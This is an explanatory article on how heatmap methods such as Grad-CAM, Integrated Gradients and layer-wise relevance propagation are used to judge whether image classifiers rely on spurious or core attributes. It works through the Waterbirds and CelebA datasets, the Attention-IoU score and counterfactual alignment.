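# Using heatmaps to tell whether an image classifier relies on spurious or core attributes

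## Groups, attributes and heatmaps

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, usually by computing a score for every available class and choosing the highest. Most are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. Inspecting those weights reveals almost nothing about why one photograph was labelled "gull" and another "sparrow". A heatmap is meant to explain the output for a single picture. It gives each region of the picture a number for its influence on one output of the network, and shows the numbers as colours over the picture. Heatmaps are also called saliency, attribution, relevance or attention maps.

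People often use heatmaps to find out whether a classifier relies on the object itself or on something that accompanied it in the training images. In a typical case from *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 search-engine images for each. It reached only 82% accuracy on test images, and heatmaps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

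There are three separate questions here: whether the network uses gender, whether using it makes the network more accurate and for whom, and whether gender is an acceptable basis for the decision. The heatmap was evidence that the network used gender, and the retraining showed that this did harm. The objection to judging by gender comes from what "doctor" and "nurse" mean, so no measurement on the network could settle the third question.

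### Waterbirds and its four groups

An attribute is any nameable property of an image, such as the kind of bird in it, the background, a person's hair colour or a hospital tag in the corner of a radiograph. A group is the set of images that share one combination of class label and attribute values. Much of the research on this subject uses the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds.

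The dataset combines birds from one collection of photographs with backgrounds from another. Each bird photograph comes with a species label and a mask marking the pixels the bird occupies, which was used to cut the bird out and paste it onto a new background. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. Water backgrounds show an ocean or natural lake, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups of very unequal size, with only 56 of the 4,795 training images showing a waterbird on land.

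In the test set, by contrast, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that the rare combinations have enough images for a decent measurement. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training set. This keeps the average comparable with what a user would see on new images with the same mix of groups as the training set.

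Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy in the group where it does worst. After ordinary training, a ResNet50, a standard image network, reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. It had classified every training image in all four groups correctly, so the failure showed only on new images. The same thing happened on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the label and gender as the attribute. Accuracy there was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images in CelebA.

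Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network on Waterbirds with a strong penalty on large weights, which stops it from memorising its training images. Average accuracy stayed at 95.7%, which hid a fall in worst-group accuracy to 21.3%. When they kept the penalty but trained the network to do well on the worst group instead of on average, worst-group accuracy was 84.6%. The images therefore show enough of the bird for the network to classify most of the difficult cases correctly, but ordinary training does little to make it use that information.

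The bird's body is a core attribute for the class "waterbird" because it is part of what the label means. The background is a spurious attribute because it correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Reliance is how much changing an attribute changes the model's output. One could measure it by replacing the lake behind a gull with a forest and comparing the model's scores for the two images. A spurious attribute on which a model relies is a shortcut. An attribute is helpful in a group if using it raises the model's accuracy on that group, and a spurious attribute can be helpful in one group and harmful in another. Low worst-group accuracy is a symptom of reliance but not a measure of it, since a network may also do badly on a rare group because it had only 56 examples to learn from.

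### How the maps are computed

The simplest map records how much a class score would move if each pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, obtain it from the derivative of the score S_c for class c with respect to the image x:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

One backward pass through the network gives the values for all pixels. Simonyan and colleagues then keep the largest absolute value across each pixel's colour channels.

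These input-gradient maps tend to look like static. The derivative can jump about between two images that no person could tell apart, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspect that this is where the noise comes from. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times, compute a map for each noisy copy and take the average:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

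The results look cleaner. They judged that by eye, having no correct map to compare with.

Another defect of the gradient is that it can vanish where the influence is large. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-line example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but it has already levelled off at x = 1, so the derivative at 2 is zero and a gradient map gives x no credit whatever. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the derivatives along a straight line from a neutral baseline image x′, usually a black one, to the actual image:

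$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The values for all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline.

Grad-CAM takes its measurements inside the network. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each position. The steps are these:

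1. Run the image through the network and take the score y^c for the class of interest, before its conversion into a probability.
2. Compute the derivative of y^c with respect to every cell of every feature map A^k in the last convolutional layer.
3. Average the derivatives over the Z cells of each feature map. The average is that map's weight: $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$
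4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them all up, and set every negative value to zero: $L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$
5. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the image and colour it in.

For older networks such as VGG, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, too few to separate a duck's feet from the water around them. The ReLU in step 4 sets negative values to zero because Selvaraju and colleagues want to keep only the regions that support the class. They reason that negative regions probably belong to some other class. They also offer a variant with the gradients negated, which highlights the regions whose removal would raise the score.

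In layer-wise relevance propagation, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the output and share it out backwards. Each unit k hands its relevance R_k down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them put in:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

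Here a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ik the weight of its connection to k. The total stays the same from layer to layer until it arrives at the pixels. (Working versions adjust the formula so that it never divides by zero.)

LIME and SHAP need no access to the network's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which fits a simple, readable model to the network's behaviour around a single input. LIME samples inputs close to the original, collects the network's predictions for them, fits a linear model with few terms, and counts the features with large coefficients as important (*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, 2019). For an image, the samples are copies with some patches blanked out. Because the samples are random, the explanation is itself somewhat uncertain.

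SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from economics for dividing a joint cost or gain. The method starts with every feature at its baseline value, switches the features one by one to their actual values, and credits each with the resulting change in output. It then averages these credits over all possible orders of switching. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to compute, so in practice the average is estimated from a sample of them.

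These methods can give different answers even for a function that is fully understood. One example is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ determines the minimum along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley rule gives each number half. They concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective. A heatmap therefore depends on the convention for dividing credit as well as on the network.

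### Signed and unsigned maps

Some heatmaps distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. In layer-wise relevance propagation, positive values are evidence for the class and negative values are evidence against it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, scales these values to between −1 and 1 and shows the positive ones in red and the negative ones in blue. The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues keeps only absolute values, so it can't show this distinction. Grad-CAM keeps only the positive values.

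The sign of a raw gradient shows whether the model's output would rise or fall if a pixel were made brighter. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark background can therefore give opposite signs, though both are balls, and they found absolute values clearer for ordinary photographs. A reader wants to know the sign of a pixel's contribution, which depends on both the gradient and the pixel's actual value. In a linear model, the contribution is the weight times the value.

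To illustrate the difference, suppose a toy classifier's score for "waterbird" is b + 2g, where b is the bird evidence and g is the background evidence. b is +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a landbird, while g is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The classifier answers "waterbird" if the score is positive and "landbird" if it is negative.

| Group | Bird's contribution | Background's contribution | Score | Answer |
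|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +2 | 3 | right |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −2 | −1 | wrong |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −2 | −3 | right |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +2 | 1 | wrong |

If 95% of the birds stand on the matching background, average accuracy is 95% and worst-group accuracy is 0%. The raw gradient is 1 for the bird and 2 for the background in every row, so the gradient map is the same for all four groups, whether the classifier is right or wrong. Integrated Gradients (with zero evidence as the baseline) and layer-wise relevance propagation both return the contributions in the table. Without signs, these maps are also the same for all four groups, showing a faint bird on a bright background. With signs, they show the background pushing towards the right answer for the waterbird on water and towards the wrong one for the waterbird on land.

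A heatmap method that deletes negative values, as Grad-CAM does, can mislead. For the waterbird on land, the map for "waterbird" keeps the bird's +1 and drops the background's −2. It shows a bright bird on an empty background, as if the classifier relied on the bird, even though the background caused the error in this group. The map for "landbird", whose score is −b − 2g, would show only the background, so readers need to know which class a map is for.

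Whether the background is spurious depends on what the label is supposed to mean, which none of these maps shows. Suppose the same classifier were used to tell lakes from forests. Every score and map would stay the same, but accuracy would rise to 100%, and the background would now be the core attribute and the bird the spurious one.

### Rival definitions of "spurious"

Researchers disagree on how to decide, independently of the heatmap, whether an attribute is spurious or core. The most convenient test is whether the attribute is part of the object, because this can be checked with a mask. The test works well for Waterbirds. It fails for the CelebA portraits, where gender shows in the same face and hair as the other attributes, and it classes context as spurious even when a sensible observer would use it too. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a cabbage butterfly whose heatmap also covers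 the leaf under it, and they don't consider this a fault.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, attribute the problem to features that correlate with the target but have no causal link to it. A hospital's marker on a chest radiograph fits this description well, since neither the marker nor pneumonia causes the other. An ordinary photograph of a duck on a lake fits it less neatly, because ducks live on lakes and so the kind of bird causally affects the background. In Waterbirds, the only link between bird and background is a decision by the people who built the dataset.

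Others call an attribute spurious when its correlation with the label is unstable. Sagawa and colleagues describe spurious correlations as heuristics that work for most training examples but do not always hold. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, similarly describe features that predict the label in training but fail to generalise in particular subpopulations. This definition can be tested with data from a second setting, but it means that whether an attribute counts as spurious depends on where the model will run. A hospital marker may be stable while the model stays in that hospital, but most people would still not want a diagnosis to rest on it.

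Delzer and Bender complain that research communities pursue the same goal with different vocabularies and mostly cite their own members. The vocabularies overlap on easy cases. But for an image of a duck on a lake, two careful people can agree about every pixel of a heatmap and still disagree about whether the heatmap shows a fault.

### When removing a spurious attribute does harm

Knowing that an attribute is spurious does not settle whether the model would be better off without it. The toy classifier would be, because b alone gets every bird right. But suppose the bird evidence is wrong one time in ten, whatever the background. A classifier that uses only b then scores 90% in every group. The classifier b + 2g still follows the background every time, so it scores 100% where the background matches, 0% where it does not, and 95% on average. Removing the background lowers average accuracy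 by five points and raises accuracy in the worst group from 0% to 90%. Whether that is an improvement depends on who is in the worst group and how a mistake affects them.

In that example the spurious attribute made up for noisy core evidence. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that removing a spurious feature can hurt accuracy even when the core features are noiseless and completely determine the label. Their smallest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and a label y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The spurious feature, s = z₁ + αz₂, adds no information beyond z₁ and z₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2, so the model learns nothing about z₂. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the analysis assumes that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares.

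Without s, that solution is y = 2z₁, which gives z₂ a weight of 0. With s, it is y = z₁ + s, whose squared weights sum to 2 instead of 4. Since s contains αz₂, this model effectively gives z₂ a weight of α. The true weight is 2, so the model that uses the spurious feature has a smaller error when α is between 0 and 4 and a larger error outside that range.

To see how groups come in, add a third core feature, again with a true weight of 2, and let s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The model with s gets the weight of z₂ exactly right and that of z₃ badly wrong (−2), while the model without s gives both a weight of 0. Taking s away therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and benefits one whose members differ mainly in z₃. (A sentence in the paper has the two groups the other way round, but its own table agrees with the order given here.)

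Another experiment used CelebA. The task was to tell whether a person was wearing lipstick, and the spurious attribute was earrings. The core model received only the photograph, while the full model also received a separate input indicating whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with the earring input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
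| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

Without the earring input, accuracy falls by one point on average, but it rises by almost 26 points for people with earrings and no lipstick and falls by almost 11 for people with both. The input helps for people with both or neither and hurts for people with only one. Khani and Liang also measured reliance directly, by giving each photograph whichever earring value was worse for the full model. The model's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 66.7%.

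The experiment used only 1,000 labelled portraits and a two-layer network, and the earrings remained visible in the photographs after the extra input was removed. In a companion experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training data grew, as the theory predicts. The loss is also not inevitable. When Khani and Liang had the full model label 50,000 more portraits and trained a core model on those labels as well, it reached 83.2% on average and kept 58.7% in the earrings-only group. A modern network with plenty of data might lose less. But according to the theory, a model deprived of one spurious feature can rely more on another, so finding a shortcut in a heatmap is not enough reason to remove it.

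### Ways to check a reading

A heatmap can look wrong because the network has learned something bad, because the heatmap method is faulty, or because the test itself feeds the network unnatural pictures. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could tell these apart. There are several partial ones:

- Masks: compare the map with the outline of the bird or the tag, bearing in mind that a faithful map of a network that uses the background ought to fall outside the bird.
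- Models with known reliance: plant a shortcut in the training data, or vary the 95% in Waterbirds, and see whether the maps follow; a reference model trained on balanced data can serve as a comparison, though Khani and Liang show that balance alone does not guarantee freedom from reliance.
- Interventions: cover the highlighted region and see whether the score moves, or randomise the network's weights and see whether the map does.
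- Prediction of errors: see whether the images whose maps fall on the suspected shortcut are the ones the network gets wrong.
- Human judgement: show people the maps and test what they conclude, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with 54 online workers, who on average rated the more accurate of two networks as more reliable although both had given the same answers.

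## Waterbirds and CelebA: scoring heatmaps against labelled attributes

Someone who suspects a shortcut can usually find a heatmap that seems to show it, so a fairer test compares heatmaps with labelled regions across thousands of images. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for this comparison and applies it to Waterbirds and to the celebrity portraits of CelebA.

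Heatmaps are meant to explain failures that group accuracies only detect. Suppose a network does badly on landbirds over water. It may be using the whole background, or a single object in it, such as a boat that appears only in water scenes. Or the landbirds over water may be mostly in flight, smaller and with their wings spread, so that the network does use the bird but has learned cues that don't suit this pose. The group's accuracy could be the same in all three cases, but the heatmap would cover the background, the boat or the wing, respectively.

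### A score for the overlap of two maps

The usual measure of how well two outlined regions agree is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. It needs regions with sharp edges, and a heatmap has none unless someone picks a cut-off. Attention-IoU uses the raw values instead. Each map M is divided by its total, which gives a map M̂ whose values add up to 1. The score for two maps is

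$$B(M_1, M_2) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (\hat{M}_1)_{ij}\,(\hat{M}_2)_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{(\hat{M}_1)_{ij} + (\hat{M}_2)_{ij}}{2}\right)^2}$$

The numerator multiplies the maps pixel by pixel, so only pixels where both have some weight contribute. The denominator averages the two maps, squares the average at every pixel and adds up the squares. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no pixel in common score 0. Brightening one map by a constant factor or enlarging both maps together does not change the score.

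For example, two maps of a four-pixel image might have the values (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). They overlap only at the second pixel, so the numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Their average is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), and the squares of its values add up to the denominator, 0.375. The score is 0.25/0.375, or 2/3. Ordinary IoU would give 1/3, because the maps share one of the three pixels they cover.

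Now let a bird occupy the first two pixels, so that its mask is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) after division by its total. The formula gives these scores for various heatmaps:

| Heatmap | Where it falls | Score against the bird mask |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | evenly over the bird | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | only on the bird's head | 0.8 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | evenly over the whole image | 0.8 |
| (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | half on the bird, half beside it | 0.67 |
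| (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | only on the background | 0 |

A map that lies entirely on the bird's head scores no better than a map that is equally bright everywhere, so a low score can mean that the network uses the background or that it uses a small part of the bird. An evenly bright map scores 0.31 when the bird fills a tenth of the image and 0.5 when it fills a fifth. Because no fixed score shows that a network ignores the bird, the score is safest for comparing networks on the same images.

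Serianni and colleagues use the formula in two ways. The mask score compares the heatmap for a target attribute t with the mask of a feature f, such as the bird or the mouth, and averages over n images:

$$\text{Mask score}(t, f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B\big(\text{GradCAM}_t(x_i),\ \text{mask}_f(x_i)\big)$$

The heatmap score compares the heatmaps for two attributes on the same image:

$$\text{Heatmap score}(t, p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B\big(\text{GradCAM}_t(x_i),\ \text{GradCAM}_p(x_i)\big)$$

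The heatmap score doesn't require masks, so it suits attributes such as gender that nobody can outline. But swapping the two attributes doesn't change the score. If the maps for lipstick and gender overlap, the lipstick classifier may be using signs of gender, the gender classifier may be using lipstick, or both may be true.

Grad-CAM produces a grid of only 7 × 7 cells for a ResNet and a 224 × 224 pixel image, and Serianni and colleagues shrink every mask to that grid. In a portrait, an eye and its eyebrow can easily fall into the same cell.

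For the portraits, the network has a single output for each attribute. It predicts "blond" if that output is positive and "not blond" if it is negative. Ordinary Grad-CAM would show the evidence for "blond" even when the prediction was "not blond", so Serianni and colleagues take the derivative of the output's absolute value instead. This gives the evidence for whichever class the network predicted. For the toy classifier's waterbird on land, it would give the "landbird" map, which shows the background, instead of the misleading "waterbird" map.

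The drawback is that the maps lose their sign. A map for a portrait that the network classifies as blond can look just like a map for one it classifies as not blond, and averaging over many portraits mixes the two. As in ordinary Grad-CAM, the maps don't show evidence against the predicted class.

### Raising the correlation in Waterbirds

To check the score, Serianni and colleagues built versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 100% of the training birds had the matching background. In the test images, every bird was equally likely to appear on either background. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on each version, then repeated the experiment with 10 EfficientNetV2-S networks per version.

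| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ResNet-18 | Worst-group accuracy, EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 60% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Between the two ends of this range, the ResNet's mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, while its score for the background rose. The EfficientNet maps changed in much the same way. Since all networks were tested on the same kind of images, the change must come from what they had learned. It is also large compared with the differences between networks trained on the same version, which had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03. On average, then, Grad-CAM's maps move off the bird as training gives the network more reason to use the background.

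The mask score fell by 42%, from 0.72 to 0.42, while worst-group accuracy fell by 74%, from 0.81 to 0.21. These figures contradict Serianni and colleagues' claim that the fall in the mask score almost exactly mirrors the proportional fall in worst-group accuracy. There is no reason to expect the two to match, because the mask score measures the heatmap's position, while accuracy depends on the number of wrong answers, and an answer flips only when the background outweighs the bird. The ResNet's worst-group accuracy did not fall between 50% and 70%, although the background was already becoming a better predictor of the label.

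A single mask score means little, as the networks trained at 100% show. In their training images, the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. They were right on only 21% of the worst group, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they evidently followed the background in most of those images. Yet their mask score for the bird was more than half of what it was after balanced training. They may have used the bird to some extent, but a map spread over a wide area would also earn part of that score. A bird score of 0.42 on an unfamiliar dataset would therefore not show how strongly the network relied on the background.

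### Seventeen attributes of a face

CelebA contains 202,599 portraits, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. (Serianni and colleagues print the number as 2,022,599, with an extra digit.) Some labels describe one part of the face, such as "Big Nose" or "Mouth Slightly Open", and others describe the whole person, such as "Male" or "Heavy Makeup". Earlier researchers found that "Big Lips" and "Heavy Makeup" were labelled inconsistently, and nobody knows what standard the labellers applied for "Male". Serianni and colleagues acknowledge that this label allows only two categories and treats people's appearance as their gender identity.

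A subset of 30,000 CelebA portraits has masks outlining 19 components, such as hair, nose and hats. Serianni and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 70% of this subset and tested them on 15%. For each of 17 attributes with an obvious place on the face, they compared the mask score for that place with worst-group accuracy. They formed the groups by combining the attribute with the label "Male".

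Here the two measures were not strongly related. Eyeglasses scored high on both. Lipstick had a fairly high worst-group accuracy but a low score for the mouth, which Serianni and colleagues attribute to lipstick's close correlation with gender. They also compared the mask scores with average precision, a measure of overall performance that does not depend on groups, and found no relation.

This does not contradict the Waterbirds result. In Waterbirds the task stayed the same and only the correlation changed, while the 17 CelebA attributes are separate tasks, some harder than others. Inconsistent labels for "Big Lips", for example, would lower accuracy no matter which region the heatmap highlighted. The masks also differ in size, so mouth and hair scores are not directly comparable.

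The choice of groups may also have affected the results. Serianni and colleagues left out any group with fewer than 1% of the test images, to avoid measuring accuracy on very few images. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA's training images, and ordinarily trained classifiers are least accurate on them. If blond men are equally rare in the smaller test set, this rule excluded the dataset's best-known failure from the comparison.

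### Comparing attribute maps with the gender map

Serianni and colleagues used the heatmap score to compare all 40 attributes with one map, the one for "Male". In the networks they tested, this map is strongest around the eyes, eyebrows and mouth, and somewhat weaker on the nose and hair. They then compared each attribute's heatmap score with its Matthews correlation with "Male", a correlation for two yes-or-no variables that runs from −1 to 1. They computed this correlation from the networks' predictions, so it can differ from the correlation between the labels.

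| Attribute | Correlation with "Male" | Heatmap score with "Male" |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | −0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Blond hair | −0.35 | 0.72 |
| Wavy hair | −0.38 | 0.65 |

Attributes more strongly correlated with gender, whether positively or negatively, tended to have higher heatmap scores. The lowest score, for black hair, was 0.63, so the heatmaps overlap considerably even for an attribute with little connection to gender, presumably because the faces are all in similar positions. There is also no reference model, trained on portraits in which gender and the attribute are balanced, to show how much overlap to expect without a shortcut.

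Lipstick has the strongest correlation and the highest heatmap score. Its map covers the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth. Its mask scores are close to those of the gender map, with only slightly more weight on the mouth. The networks probably use the whole face to predict whether someone is a woman, and use that as evidence of lipstick. Eye makeup could also explain part of this pattern, since people who wear lipstick probably often wear eye makeup too.

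The mustache result is more informative because it differs between groups. In CelebA, nearly everyone with a mustache is labelled "Male", as are about half of the people without one. The heatmap score for mustache and gender was 0.94 for people not labelled "Male", 0.82 for men without a mustache, and 0.84 for men with one. Serianni and colleagues conclude that the networks rely heavily on gender to decide that a woman has no mustache, and less so when they judge a man.

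That makes sense, because women almost never have mustaches, while men may or may not. A mustache and a mouth lie in the same part of the face for both sexes, so their position alone does not explain the difference, although the gender map may differ between men and women. The finding also depends on taking the absolute value of the output. In the women's portraits, ordinary Grad-CAM would highlight evidence for a mustache and miss the evidence for "no mustache".

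If the reading is right, gender is a spurious attribute that helps the network classify women, because it almost always gives the correct answer for them. It could cause errors on women with facial hair, but CelebA has too few such portraits to measure this. For most of the people concerned, the network probably makes fewer mistakes by using gender, so a heatmap that matches the gender map does not show that it makes more.

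### Attributes that share a location

Eyeglasses don't fit the general trend. Their correlation with "Male" is only 0.26, yet their heatmap score is 0.86. The heatmaps for both attributes highlight the area around the eyes and eyebrows. Serianni and colleagues suspected that the classifiers used different features in the same place. A heatmap can't show that difference because it records only position, not shape, colour or texture.

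To test this, Serianni and colleagues trained one set of networks to recognise gender using only portraits with glasses and another using only portraits without. The gender map stayed on the eye region in the networks trained without glasses, but moved mainly to the mouth in those trained with them. They reason that glasses cover the features around the eyes that reveal gender, and that the high heatmap score therefore comes from glasses and those features sharing a location, not from reliance on gender.

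The networks trained without glasses support this better. Their heatmaps highlighted the eyes even though there were no glasses, so the eye region must contain other evidence of gender. The networks trained with glasses are weaker evidence, because glasses don't help predict gender when everyone wears them. A network that had previously treated glasses as a sign of a man would also have to use other evidence.

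Neither set of networks was trained to recognise glasses, so the experiment does not directly test whether the glasses classifier uses gender. It is unlikely to, because eyeglasses had the highest normalised average precision of all attributes, 0.998. Using a weak correlation with gender would barely improve the accuracy of a network that already detects the frames so reliably.

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) compares two classifiers trained on CelebA, one for "pointy nose" and one for "big nose". It computes heatmaps for the same portrait with input gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third gradient method. All the maps highlight the nose and look alike for both classifiers, so anyone comparing them would conclude that the classifiers use the same feature.

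Cohen and colleagues propose to change the picture instead. Their method, counterfactual alignment, finds out whether removing the evidence for one attribute also changes the output for another:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, turns the portrait into a short code z₀. Its decoder D can turn a code back into a portrait.
2. The method changes the code in the direction that lowers the output of the base classifier f_b, for instance "pointy nose": $z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda\,\frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}$
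3. It increases the step λ until the output has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise again.
4. The decoder produces the altered portrait, a counterfactual image, which should still look like a plausible face.
5. A second classifier f₁, for instance "big nose", receives the rebuilt portrait before and after the change.

The result is the relative change, the second classifier's change in output divided by that of the base classifier. With x for the rebuilt portrait before the change and x′ for the portrait after it, the formula is

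$$\text{Relative change} = \frac{f_1(x') - f_1(x)}{f_b(x') - f_b(x)}$$

A value near 1 means that both outputs fall together, 0 means that the second output does not change, and a negative value means that it rises. The relative change from "pointy nose" to "big nose" was −0.86, so when the edit lowers the output for a pointy nose by 0.6, the output for a big nose typically rises by about 0.5. The value in the other direction was −0.42. The classifiers respond to nose shape in opposite ways, which the heatmaps had not shown.

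Relative change can also differ depending on which attribute's evidence is removed, so it can address the question that the heatmap score leaves open for lipstick. Removing the evidence for lipstick raised the output for "male" (a relative change of −0.41), and removing the evidence for "male" raised the output for lipstick (−0.39). The evidence for each attribute seems to affect the output for the other. But these classifiers are not the networks that Serianni and colleagues trained, and they share all their layers except the last, which might itself lead them to share features.

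To check the method, Cohen and colleagues built a classifier with a known fault by adding 0.3 times the output for arched eyebrows to the output for smiling. On an example portrait, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the altered portrait showed different eyebrows. An older counterfactual method, which changes the pixels directly, covered the face with small swirls. It lowered the output for smiling without affecting the output for arched eyebrows, so it missed the fault. An intervention is informative only if it changes the features that people care about.

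The method also showed that correlations between labels can be a misleading guide to which attributes share features. "Male" and "big nose" are correlated in both the labels and the predictions, but their relative change was low. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are only weakly correlated in the labels, yet removing the evidence for a pointy nose lowered the output for smiling, with a relative change of 0.29.

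Counterfactual alignment also has limitations. The autoencoder can't remove a feature it doesn't represent, and Cohen and colleagues report that theirs had difficulty altering the birds in Waterbirds. The second classifier may also be faulty. If a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both give lower outputs for beaches, their outputs will fall together when a beach appears, even though the drop has little to do with cows or chickens. Similarly, a classifier with a name like "big nose" may be using something other than the feature it was meant to detect.

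### Does blond hair hide a confounder?

Blond and wavy hair occupy the same region and have similar correlations with "Male" (−0.35 and −0.38), but the heatmap score with gender is 0.72 for blond hair and 0.65 for wavy hair. The difference arises mainly around the eyes and nose, where the map for blond hair has more weight. Serianni and colleagues consider two explanations. Labels for wavy hair are less consistent, which might make its maps less reliable. The networks do recognise wavy hair less well, with a normalised average precision of 0.80, compared with 0.96 for blond hair. The other explanation is a confounder, an unlabelled property associated with both blond hair and gender.

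To decide between them, they retrained the networks on sets of portraits with target correlations between the hair attribute and "Male" ranging from −0.5 to −0.1. All the sets for a given attribute were the same size. If the correlation in the training labels caused the overlap with the gender map, a weaker correlation should reduce the overlap.

The trend held for wavy hair, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.78. Kendall's τ measures how consistently two quantities rise and fall together (1 for always, 0 for no tendency). There was no significant trend for blond hair. The paper reports τ as 0.007 in the text and 0.073 in the figure, but both values are close to zero. Serianni and colleagues infer that blond hair may have a hidden confounder, which keeps the bias in place when the label proportions change.

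The experiment shows that the heatmap score for blond hair did not respond detectably to the correlation. A confounder would account for that, and there are plausible candidates, since earlier researchers had found hidden biases in CelebA involving hair length and the visible area of hair. But several other explanations fit as well:

- The plotted correlations for blond hair cover a range of only about −0.25 to −0.40, compared with −0.20 to −0.60 for wavy hair. A real trend is harder to find in a narrower range.
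- Serianni and colleagues changed the correlation by leaving portraits out. This can reduce the number of blond women, but it can't add blond men, who are the people a network needs to see to learn that blond hair and being a woman are different things.
- Blond people often have light eyebrows. A network could use eyebrow colour as evidence of hair colour, whatever the proportion of men. Its map would then overlap with the gender map around the eyes without any reliance on gender.

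The last explanation raises the same problem as the eyeglasses, and Serianni and colleagues did not run a comparable test for it. They could have covered or recoloured the eyebrows and measured the change in the output for blond hair.

Counterfactual alignment gives some independent evidence that the blond-hair and gender classifiers share a location more than they share features. For an ordinary blond-hair classifier, Cohen and colleagues measured a relative change of only −0.05 with the gender classifier, on 1,024 test portraits balanced for gender and hair colour. The figure for lipstick was −0.41, though with a different set of classifiers. If the blond-hair classifier depended heavily on a hidden property that also revealed gender, removing the evidence for blond hair should have changed the gender output more. The result doesn't rule out a confounder, because the autoencoder may have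 failed to alter such a property.

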